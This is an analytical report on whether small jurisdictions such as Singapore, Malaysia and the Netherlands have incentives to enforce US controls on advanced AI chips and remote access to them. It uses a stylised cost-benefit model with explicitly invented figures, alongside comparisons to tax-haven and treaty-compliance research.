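# Enforcement incentives of small jurisdictions under a frontier AI regime

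## The restrictions on AI chips and training, and the states asked to enforce them

A frontier AI regime is a set of existing or proposed rules that restricts who may obtain advanced AI chips or train the most capable AI models. The main one in force is the United States' controls on exports of the most powerful chips, which are chiefly meant to keep them from China. For chip exports, the United States is therefore the rule-setting state and China the targeted state. But much of the trade runs through other places. Companies in Singapore bill for the chips, data centres in Malaysia run them, and a Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their circuits.

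In this report, a small jurisdiction is a state or territory that cannot set the regime's rules and depends on larger states for chips, markets or protection. Singapore, Malaysia and the Netherlands qualify, as do Indonesia and Brazil despite their large populations. A small jurisdiction abstains when it leaves a restriction unenforced, openly or by neglect, without opposing it. From outside, abstaining can look much like being short of staff.

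### Why governments control AI through chips

The computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models is usually called compute. The chips that provide it are harder to pass around than software, which can be copied easily, or research ideas, which spread through papers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) bases the case for controlling chips on four properties. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one building that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to hand over, and officials can count them. Very few firms can make them, so a government with influence over those firms has influence over everyone else's supply.

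The same work acknowledges that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. To learn that, the owner has to monitor customers' workloads and report on them, which raises privacy concerns, and has to separate AI work from the ordinary computing that most data centres also do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists further limits. Better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs, some chips may be unrecorded, and countries shut out of the market may eventually build their own chip industries. Restrictions on chips therefore work best while supply stays concentrated, and nobody knows how long that will last.

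### Export rules are law and training limits are proposals

Two kinds of restriction rely on chips, and they require different things from the states that enforce them. Export rules govern who gets the hardware. A single state writes them, and they already bind companies. International limits on training, which exist only as proposals, would govern how anyone, including lawful owners, uses the hardware. The proposals usually set a training-compute threshold, which caps the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train one model.

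A customs service can do much to enforce an export rule by watching what crosses the border, but it could do little to enforce a training limit, because the forbidden training happens inside a building on chips that arrived legally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could rule out covert dangerous development if they accounted for nearly all AI chips and could verify that those chips were doing something else. Accounting for chips overlaps with export enforcement, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats export controls as a testing ground for later agreements. A country that declined to join such an agreement might become a compute haven, attracting AI developers by not applying limits that others apply, much as a tax haven attracts profits.

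### The road to the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies could still get chips smuggled in through third countries, buy them through a subsidiary abroad, or rent time on chips that somebody else owned. Smuggling is the clearest form of diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a buyer or use that the rules forbid.

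In November 2023 BIS extended its controls to the subsidiaries. Exporters now needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operated. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

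Quartz (2026) described the issue as whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia could acquire high-end Nvidia processors through overseas subsidiaries without the required licences. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, stating in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test still applied and had applied since 2023. Until further notice, bona fide data-centre operators could keep running chips they already had.

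Renting was more awkward to restrict, because BIS had long treated it as not covered by the law. Remote access means that a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the old position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider shipped nothing to the user. According to National Law Review (2026), demand for chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres supplied Chinese customers over the network.

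### What the rule requires

BIS closed most of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. (Its text refers to "super intelligence" chips, because an executive order substitutes that term for "artificial intelligence".)

Anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence. BIS chose these five because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries with such a requirement, up from about 40. Applications for one of them, the United Arab Emirates, carry a presumption of approval, while those for the five are reviewed case by case. The review considers US security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls,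 and its coordination with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on its government's record on export controls.

An exporter does not need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports identifying the parties, the product, the quantity and the final destination. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data hall in Malaysia with AI chips without a licence application, while a local competitor has to wait for US approval.

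The other main part applies worldwide and concerns customers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of each operation)

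The formula counts each multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, twice because it consists of a multiplication and an addition. It includes bit length to correct for precision, since a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, does 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832 TPP. It therefore takes 758 H100s to reach the 12 million threshold. Four of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks, which hold 72 processors each, are enough to cross it. The threshold is low compared with the Diffusion Rule, which would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

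Suppose a data centre in a third country owns 800 H100s and rents all of them to a Chinese company. That is about 12.7 million TPP, so the suppliers needed a licence. If the Chinese company rents only 700, the total falls to about 11.1 million, which is under the threshold. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now reads its 2023 rule as already covering chips for a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half the capacity. Renting 700 of the 800 chips meets that test, while renting 700 in a data centre with 2,000 would meet neither test.

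BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by splitting capacity among sites that work as one pool. They cannot use a middleman either, because the control also covers customers from any country who train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. It excludes systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those online shops use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), data centres that already sell large amounts of compute to Chinese customers must have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027. The control does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Host governments have presumably noticed that, as far as this rule goes, a Chinese company can rent in Texas what it could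 not rent in Malaysia without a licence.

It is uncertain whether the law supports all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for explicit power over remote access through the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. If a court decided that BIS needs that explicit power, the licence requirement for the five countries would probably survive, but the control on renting might not.

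The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. AI models can still be subject to export controls. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

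### Why an American rule reaches goods abroad

US export law, unlike that of most countries, still applies after goods have left port, a principle US agencies sum up as "the law follows the goods". It covers re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country. BIS has greatly expanded what counts as a transfer. Under the November rule, chips undergo a "transfer" if their owner starts renting them to a forbidden customer, even if they stay in the same rack with the same owner. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) stresses that this binds whoever holds the chips, even a company that had no part in the original export.

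US export law also covers chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan or South Korea with certain US technology, software or equipment is subject to that law, and remains so after it is built into a foreign server. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it scrapped the rest of the Diffusion Rule. Foreign products with only a small share of American content normally fall outside US controls, but BIS has removed that allowance where a party knows that the end use is prohibited.

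The US can claim jurisdiction over chips abroad, but it depends on local states for much of the enforcement. Suppose a reseller in one country buys a hundred servers, declares a data centre in a second country as their destination, and sells them to someone else. BIS can question the American manufacturer, which is liable only if it knew what the reseller intended, and it can fine the reseller from Washington. But to find the servers, it needs the local state to read customs entries, open a warehouse and demand the reseller's books. It also needs the local state to keep a company registry that records the reseller's true owners, and to arrest and extradite anyone it wants to put on trial.

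Avellar and Grunewald similarly write that once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. They add that BIS lacks money and modern technology, and that the $450 million the administration has requested for it in fiscal year 2027 would not make up the shortfall. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of the export controls, which rely on someone being able to check end use after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

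Washington can withhold the next shipment of chips on its own. This is a strong threat against a data-centre operator who will want new chips every year or two, but it does little to deter a shell company set up for one deal.

### Transit hub, host and supplier state

Small jurisdictions come into the chip trade in three ways, and a single place can combine them.

A transit hub is a jurisdiction through which companies sell, bill or ship chips on to other places. Singapore is the clearest case. According to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported chip revenue, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says this is because the vast majority of the chips go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. If so, Singapore's customs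 officers have few chips to inspect, but the state can still get the paperwork because the companies, bank accounts and invoices are under its law.

A host is a jurisdiction where AI data centres stand, whoever owns or uses them. Malaysia has drawn nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Along with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, it regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above its economic rank. This makes it a compute-rich jurisdiction, meaning one with far more AI data-centre capacity or control over chip supply than its size suggests. Unlike a transit hub, a host can send an inspector to look at the machines, but it also has more to lose from doing so, because the operators are investors it worked to attract.

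A supplier state is home to firms that make hard-to-replace chips, memory or chip-making machines. The Netherlands is one because of ASML, whose most advanced lithography machines fall under the American controls. Supplier states enforce the controls before a chip exists, and companies do much of the work. The November rule adds to that work by giving chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls when its designer is based in China, in certain other listed countries or in one of the five newly licensed ones. These firms must therefore check where each design customer and its ultimate parent are based.

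### Enforcement as a scale

Small jurisdictions usually enforce the American rules only in part. A government can make diversion an offence at home, require its own licences for chips that enter or leave, inspect warehouses and data centres, prosecute people who lie on customs forms, or pass what it learns to BIS. These steps differ greatly in cost and visibility. A new law takes little money and everyone can see it, while inspections take trained staff and outsiders rarely learn whether they were thorough. Avellar and Grunewald rate checking export documents as unintrusive but of low effectiveness, because people forge documents, and on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive.

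Governments also skip steps on the scale. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as its ministers openly say. But in February 2025 its police and customs service began investigating several companies for possible false declarations when buying servers, which is an offence under Singapore's own law. In June 2025 US officials, with Singapore's cooperation, carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed, a data-centre company that came under that investigation. After the November rule, Wong offered to facilitate further checks and said that the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their chips. Singapore does not take the first step on the scale, but it probably does more on inspection and information than many states with stricter statutes.

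Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that data-centre operators should comply with the American restrictions, but his statement alone does not commit the government to anything. Malaysia has also announced that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the ministry compares the two figures, it could identify a data centre that has declared a thousand chips but draws only enough electricity for three hundred.

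BIS has a stake in where each government falls on this scale. In the November rule, it warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict trade with them, but it has not defined "tolerate". The threat resembles secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties for dealing with a sanctioned country or firm.

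## How a state weighs enforcing against abstaining

BIS's warning to countries that tolerate evasion will change a government's conduct only if that government expects to lose more by ignoring it than by acting on it. An inequality sets out the comparison. A state enforces if

p·S + R + H > C + G + q·T

The left side adds up what the state gains by enforcing. Here p is the chance that the rule-setting state punishes lax enforcement, and S is the loss if it does. According to The Vanguard USA, the measures under consideration include import restrictions and additions to the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign firms. R is the reward for enforcing, such as easier access to chips. H is the state's own gain in safety if the restriction holds.

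The right side is the total cost of enforcing. C is the administrative cost, mainly inspectors and courts. G is the business the state forgoes, from resale margins to data-centre investment. q is the chance that the targeted state retaliates, and T is the loss if it does.

This is a simplification made for this report, and a finance ministry is unlikely to calculate it precisely. The figures below, in per cent of annual GDP, are invented and only show how the terms interact. Later sections give evidence on the real size of G, S and T.

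The core of the idea comes from the study of treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that a punishment can hold an agreement together only if the violator would lose at least as much from it as it would gain from the violation. Whether the punishment is fair, or matches the harm to others, doesn't affect whether it deters. Their model covers two countries cutting tariffs. The inequality also accounts for the chance that the punishment never comes and the chance that a third country punishes the state for complying.

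### Three invented states

| | Transit hub | Host | Supplier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment (p) and loss (S) | 0.5 and 2 | 0.3 and 1.5 | 0.2 and 1 |
| p·S | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Reward (R) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Safety gain (H) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gain from enforcing** | **1.2** | **0.55** | **0.5** |
| Administrative cost (C) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Business forgone (G) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
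| Chance of retaliation (q) and loss (T) | 0.1 and 1 | 0.2 and 1.5 | 0.6 and 2 |
| q·T | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| **Cost of enforcing** | **0.45** | **1.2** | **1.65** |
| Choice | enforces | abstains | abstains |

The transit hub earns little from each chip, because its companies only bill for the chips or pass them on, and losing trade with the United States would hurt it badly. It would therefore keep enforcing unless it thought the chance of being punished for abstaining was below one in eight.

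The host has much more business at stake and thinks punishment less likely, so it abstains. If Washington convinced it that the chance of punishment was 0.8, its gain from enforcing would rise to 1.3 and it would enforce. The host would switch at a chance of about 0.73. Washington could therefore change the host's decision without increasing the punishment.

The supplier state abstains because it expects the targeted state to retaliate heavily. Threats from Washington cannot change that decision at the sizes in the table, because even certain punishment would raise the gain from enforcing to only 1.3 per cent of GDP, against a cost of 1.65 per cent. The state will enforce only if the reward exceeds 1.45 per cent of GDP, nearly five times the figure in the table, or if something lowers the risk of retaliation.

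The inequality assumes that a state which enforces is safe from punishment, which makes enforcing look better than it is. Real states have no such guarantee. Singapore helped American officials to inspect Megaspeed in 2025, but BIS still put it on its list of five risky destinations in November 2026. Suppose the transit hub thinks it would face a 0.4 chance of punishment even if it enforced. Enforcing then lowers the chance by only 0.1, which is worth 0.2 per cent of GDP. The total gain falls to 0.4 per cent, just short of the cost, so the hub abstains.

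### Why a state's own safety gain is small

H is zero in all three cases, which is probably close to the truth for a state acting alone. Some governments may see no danger to themselves in Chinese companies having advanced chips. Even a government that shares the US government's concern gains little safety from its own efforts, because this safety is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it.

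How little it gains depends on how the efforts of different states combine. The traditional assumption in economics was that contributions to a public good simply add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other possibilities. If x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions and X is the amount that everyone gets, then

- for a weakest-link good, X is the smallest of the contributions, as when an island floods at the lowest point in its ring of dikes;
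- for a best-shot good, X is the largest of the contributions, and the others add nothing.

Chip controls roughly resemble both. Smugglers can choose among transit hubs, so controls on smuggling are only about as strict as those at the laxest hub that can handle the volume. Making an advanced chip, by contrast, requires lithography machines, a chip factory and memory, so a state that is the only possible supplier of one of these can stop production on its own by withholding it.

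For a transit hub, H therefore depends on what the other hubs do. Suppose a barrier with no gaps would be worth 0.5 per cent of GDP to a hub, and any one of nine other hubs could open a gap by not enforcing. If each of the nine has a 90 per cent chance of enforcing, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, and H is about 0.19 per cent of GDP. If each has a 70 per cent chance, all nine enforce only 4 per cent of the time, and H is 0.02 per cent. Similarly, according to *Tax havens compliance with international standards* (2016), under some conditions a tax haven that complies alone does nothing to reduce the tax base that other countries lose.

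A supplier state has less reason to enforce if another state may do it anyway. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, models parties who each benefit if a shared system holds, bear the cost of their own effort, and choose that effort in their own interest. With a best-shot good, where the outcome depends only on the greatest single effort, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort. For chips that party is presumably the United States, whose companies make equipment that chip factories need, so a supplier state can hope that Washington will act with or without its help.

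Varian finds that with a weakest-link good, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability for everyone, because no party gains by taking more care than the least careful one. Adding parties whose costs differ makes the system less reliable, because one of them may have a very high cost of effort.

Hirshleifer expected less free riding with weakest-link goods than with ordinary ones, because a party that slacks loses the benefit along with everyone else. He expected more with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it. That would make transit hubs easier to recruit than supplier states. But the prediction depends on a weak link gaining nothing from being weak, and a lax hub gains diverted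 trade.

Varian also argues that making a party pay whenever a weakest-link system fails, however careful it was, generally does not produce the right amount of effort. A better rule sets a standard of care and charges only those who fall below it. BIS has set no such standard for countries that "tolerate" evasion, so a transit hub cannot tell how many inspections would be enough.

### When the neighbours enforce

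A neighbour's decision to enforce can raise both G and p for the states that stay lax. G rises because they receive the diverted trade, and p rises because there are fewer of them, which makes each easier to single out.

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models the rise in G. A high-tax country wants to close two havens that compete on fees for its residents' money. Some of the money will go to only one of the havens, for reasons such as language or distance, and some is mobile and goes wherever the fee is lowest. Suppose 10 per cent of the money is tied to each haven, another 20 per cent is mobile, and the highest possible fee is 40 per cent. While both havens are open, competition holds each one's expected income down to 4 per cent of all the money. If one closes, the other can charge the full fee on both its tied money and the mobile money, and earns 12 per cent.

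Buying out the second haven has become three times as expensive. The model's high-tax country can profitably close both havens with a joint offer that pays out only if both accept, but it always loses by making offers one at a time. If it closes just one haven, it ends up worse off than if it had left both alone. (The model uses payments instead of threats, mainly to keep the algebra simple.)

Transit hubs may compete for resale business in much the same way. If G for the hub in the table tripled from 0.3 to 0.9, its cost of enforcing would rise to 1.05, and enforcing would still be worthwhile, but only narrowly. It would stop enforcing if G itself rose above 1.05.

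There is good evidence that money moves from jurisdictions that adopt stricter rules to those that have not. In 2009 the G20 pressed tax havens to sign treaties promising to share bank information. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used data from the Bank for International Settlements to follow deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. When a haven signed a treaty with a country, that country's residents cut their deposits there by about 11 per cent. Their deposits rose in havens that had no treaty with their country, and two years after the crackdown began the total held in havens had not changed. The data do not separate tax evaders from companies with legitimate accounts, so the 11 per cent may understate how strongly evaders reacted.

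The same crackdown shows that standing out can be dangerous. In April 2009 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 42 havens that had not signed enough treaties, and the G20 threatened them with sanctions. Most of the havens had refused such treaties for a decade, but within five days all of them had promised to sign the required 12, because none wanted to be the last one on the list.

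A rule-setting state can pursue only a limited number of governments at a time. If it can act against two a year and ten are lax, each faces a probability p of about 0.2 of being targeted that year. If eight of the ten reform, the remaining two should expect the state to act against them. BIS can also add countries to its list of risky destinations after the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A country that picks up the trade Malaysia loses could become the sixth on that list.

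Which effect is larger depends on how easily the trade moves. Suppose the host's neighbours enforce and p rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If G rises only from 0.8 to 1.0, enforcing now gains the host 1.45 and costs 1.4, so it switches to enforcing. If G doubles to 1.6, the cost is 2.0 and the host keeps abstaining. A reseller can register a company in another country within weeks, while a data centre takes years to build. Remote customers can move quickly, but only to places with spare chips. Displacement is therefore likely to be fastest among transit hubs. Among hosts, it depends on how much capacity is idle.

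### Visible laws and thin enforcement

A government can also pass a law and enforce it only lightly. Suppose the host requires permits for AI chips but seldom inspects anyone. Washington sees the law, and the chance of punishment falls from 0.3 to 0.1, which saves the host 0.3. The host also gets half the reward, worth 0.05. The law costs 0.02 to run and drives away a tenth of the business, a loss of 0.08. Since most of the trade continues, the targeted state has little reason to retaliate, and the expected loss from retaliation is only 0.075. The host gains 0.35 and loses 0.175, which leaves it 0.175 better off than doing nothing. Full enforcement would have left it 0.65 worse off than doing nothing, so light enforcement is its best choice.

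Tax havens did something similar in 2009, when almost a third of the treaties they signed were with other havens. Johannesen and Zucman attribute this to a wish to reach 12 treaties without conceding much. Even the useful treaties required a government to name the taxpayer it suspected before it could ask for information. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, while one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

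In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for all high-performance American AI chips that enter or leave the country. Ying Xian Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* quotes the trade ministry as saying that it "will not tolerate the misuse of its jurisdiction". An analyst at the brokerage TA Securities described the step as an effort to avoid becoming a target of export controls. That same month, Washington threatened a 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods and warned about goods rerouted through third countries. All this fits the model, but a law adopted under pressure can still be enforced. The number of permits that officials refuse would be better evidence of enforcement than the text of the law.

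A state finds it hardest to keep enforcing weakly when outsiders can check the results themselves. For over two decades, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges ran to at least several times the legal limit. In 1978 they agreed to require separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors can check for these tanks in port, and port states could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues note that compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent is counting the servers in a data hall.

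### Unwilling or unable

The inequality treats lax enforcement as a decision. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that deliberate violation is rare, at least for treaties. They give three more common explanations: the rule is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to carry it out, or the changes it requires take time.

The point Chayes and Chayes make about means applies closely to chips. Any government can obey a ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it only has to refrain from testing. A government that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes regulations and people to enforce them. Chip controls also require a government to change what others do, since the smugglers are private companies. Rich countries struggle with this too. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's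 secret nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from firms in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to work best. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully met its requirement to report their consumption. Most of those that had not reported were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

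Downs and colleagues reply that good compliance records mostly reflect easy treaties. They compare judging treaties by compliance alone to judging school orchestras by the number of wrong notes without asking how hard the pieces were. They argue that compliance has to be weighed against a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of a return to the old tariffs for two periods is enough to keep both complying. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of a permanent return cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

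They also find cases where states clearly had the means to comply but didn't. States often broke the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions. Monitoring catches is expensive, but many of the main offenders were developed countries that could have paid for it. These countries saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the limits.

For chip controls, depth varies widely from one country to another. A state that handles hardly any AI chips gives up almost nothing by enforcing the American rules, so its good record is weak evidence of how a busy transit hub will behave. Where G is large, the argument of Downs and colleagues seems the stronger one. It can be tested by paying for inspectors and seeing whether enforcement follows. If outside aid covered all of the host's administrative cost, its cost of enforcing would fall only from 1.2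 to 1.1, still twice the gain of 0.55. Another host, with C at 0.9 and G at only 0.1, has a cost of 1.3. The same kind of aid would lower that to 0.4, below the gain, so this host was willing to enforce and needed only the aid.

Even this test can mislead, because a government that likes the trade may keep its customs office short of staff on purpose. Applying it too early can also mislead. The rule on remote access is only weeks old, and data centres with large Chinese customers still have time to get their licences, so a state that looks lax in December 2026 may only be slow.

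### Divided governments and foreign rules

The ministries within a government also have different interests. In a typical host, the investment ministry brought in the data centres and would have to explain their departure, the foreign ministry hears the American complaints, and customs does the work of enforcement. Chayes and Chayes observe that officials who dislike a rule seldom propose breaking it and instead argue about what it means. An argument over a word like "tolerate" could last for years.

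Gains and losses are distributed just as unequally outside government. Every exporter would share the cost of punishment, while the gains from lax enforcement go to a few companies that know exactly what they would lose if the state enforced. Downs and colleagues describe the same imbalance in trade policy, where leaders give in to protectionist industries when the political reward exceeds any credible penalty. If the transit hub's ministers give a dollar lost by chip resellers four times the weight of a dollar lost by anyone else, G counts as 1.2 and the cost of enforcing becomes 1.35. The hub then abstains, although the country as a whole would be better off enforcing.

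The objection from sovereignty is harder to express as a percentage of GDP. Chayes and Chayes expect states to keep treaties partly because they consented to them and shaped them to suit their interests. Malaysia neither consented to the American chip rules nor shaped them. Enforcing them means using its own police to carry out a foreign statute against companies that may have broken no Malaysian law, and voters may resent that regardless of the effect on trade. One could add a term for this objection to the right side of the inequality. The term would probably grow when Washington makes its threats in public, so a more public threat could increase both the gain from enforcing and the resistance to it.

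Governments can reduce that cost by enforcing their own laws instead. Singapore's investigation of server buyers, for instance, is based on its law against false declarations. Malaysia's permit requirement lets its officials stop chip shipments without citing an American regulation.

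## Diversion through third countries and the work of stopping it

The domestic laws a government can use depend on how Chinese companies get computing power. Someone can buy chips for use in one country and then ship them to China, or Chinese customers can rent remote access to chips that stay abroad. Outlook India treats these as separate problems because a shipment moves controlled equipment across a border, while renting raises questions about who the users are and which restrictions apply to them.

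### Hardware shipped on to China

An American prosecution from October 2026 gives an idea of how the hardware route works. According to Outlook India, prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million to China. The charges, which are unproven, allege that the conspirators bought the servers with false end-user documents, sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to Chinese buyers. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur first.

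A local authority has several chances to notice a shipment like this. One is in a free-trade zone, an area, often at an airport, where goods can land and leave without formally entering the country.

| Stage | What a local authority can see | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration | The buyer's directors and declared owners | To demand proof of who ultimately owns the company |
| Purchase | The buyer's statement about where the servers will be used | To prosecute a false statement and obtain the supplier's records |
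| Import | The declared goods, their value and the importer | To make importers report AI chips or get a permit |
| Free-trade zone | Cargo waiting for its next flight or ship | To open cargo that never enters the domestic market |
| Data centre | The installed machines and the electricity they draw | To enter the building and check the machines against import records |
| Re-export | The declared goods and their next destination | To require a permit and compare the cargo with the paperwork |

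Company registers are probably the least useful of these. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* points out that many Chinese technology firms sit under several layers of holding companies, often in places with limited transparency such as the British Virgin Islands or Hong Kong, and that mergers and reorganisations keep changing these layers. A registrar in Kuala Lumpur can ask a company to name its parent, but cannot make officials in the British Virgin Islands disclose who owns that parent.

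An inspector who counts 5,000 chips in a data centre learns little about diversion without knowing how many the company brought into the country. If customs does not record AI chips separately when they arrive, the inspector has no import figure to compare with the count.

Some diversion shows up in ordinary trade records. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It counted only chips that the documents named, so its total leaves out shipments that were falsely declared. Customs officers in those countries could have found the 50 shipments from the paperwork alone.

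### Computing power rented from abroad

The rental route leaves customs officials with much less evidence. A cloud company imports chips, perhaps honestly, and installs them in a data centre. It often uses colocation, renting space from a separate operator that supplies the building and electricity. The cloud company then sells computing time to its customers. No equipment leaves the country, so no one files an export declaration naming China.

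To follow this route, an authority has to know who the customers are. It needs the power to demand contracts and payment records from the cloud company as well as from the building's operator, who may not know who is using the machines. It then has to trace each customer's ultimate parent, where holding companies are again a problem.

Malaysia does not require data centres to name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Nvidia has therefore probably known more about the users of some Malaysian data centres than the Malaysian government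 has.

The government wants to change this, but its planned disclosure rule will apply only to chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The trade ministry was still collecting information about customers and did not yet have details of those based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thinks the lack of details is understandable, since operators never had to disclose their customers before and most have signed confidentiality agreements with them.

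A separate ministry is drafting a data-centre bill that it expects to reach Parliament in 2027. If the duty to disclose has to wait for that bill, it will almost certainly come after the February deadline by which data centres with large Chinese customers need an American licence. American officials would then be judging Malaysian data centres before the Malaysian government had a full list of their users.

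### Malaysia's permit rule and the airport seizures

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry issued Directive No. 1/2025, a permit rule for advanced AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, anyone planning such a shipment must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may be used for a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether to permit the shipment.

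The phrase "restricted activity" makes the directive narrower than it looks. The directive rests on a catch-all power in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the ministry control goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Under that power, a restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them, or a transaction with someone involved in such work. Exporting chips to a Chinese internet company that wants to train a chatbot does not obviously qualify. Baker McKenzie says it is not yet clear how closely the ministry will examine such exports.

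The ministry describes its own rule more broadly. In a statement reported in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, it said that exporting, re-exporting or transhipping high-performance American AI chips requires a permit, without limiting this to weapons. A defendant in a smuggling trial would have good reason to argue for the narrower reading. The ministry also confirmed that importing the chips requires no permit.

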